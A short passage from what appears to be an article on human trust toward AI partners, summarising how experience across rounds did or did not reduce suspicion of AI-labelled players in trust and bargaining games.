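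Experience doesn't reliably correct a false suspicion either. In the Chinese trust game, people invested more in AI partners as the rounds went by, and in Alarcon and colleagues' experiment they gradually took more risks with the robot than with the person. But in the group bargaining game, the penalty for the AI label did not clearly change over ten rounds. Players could often make a deal with a human instead, so they had less need to find out whether the "AI" would have been a good partner.
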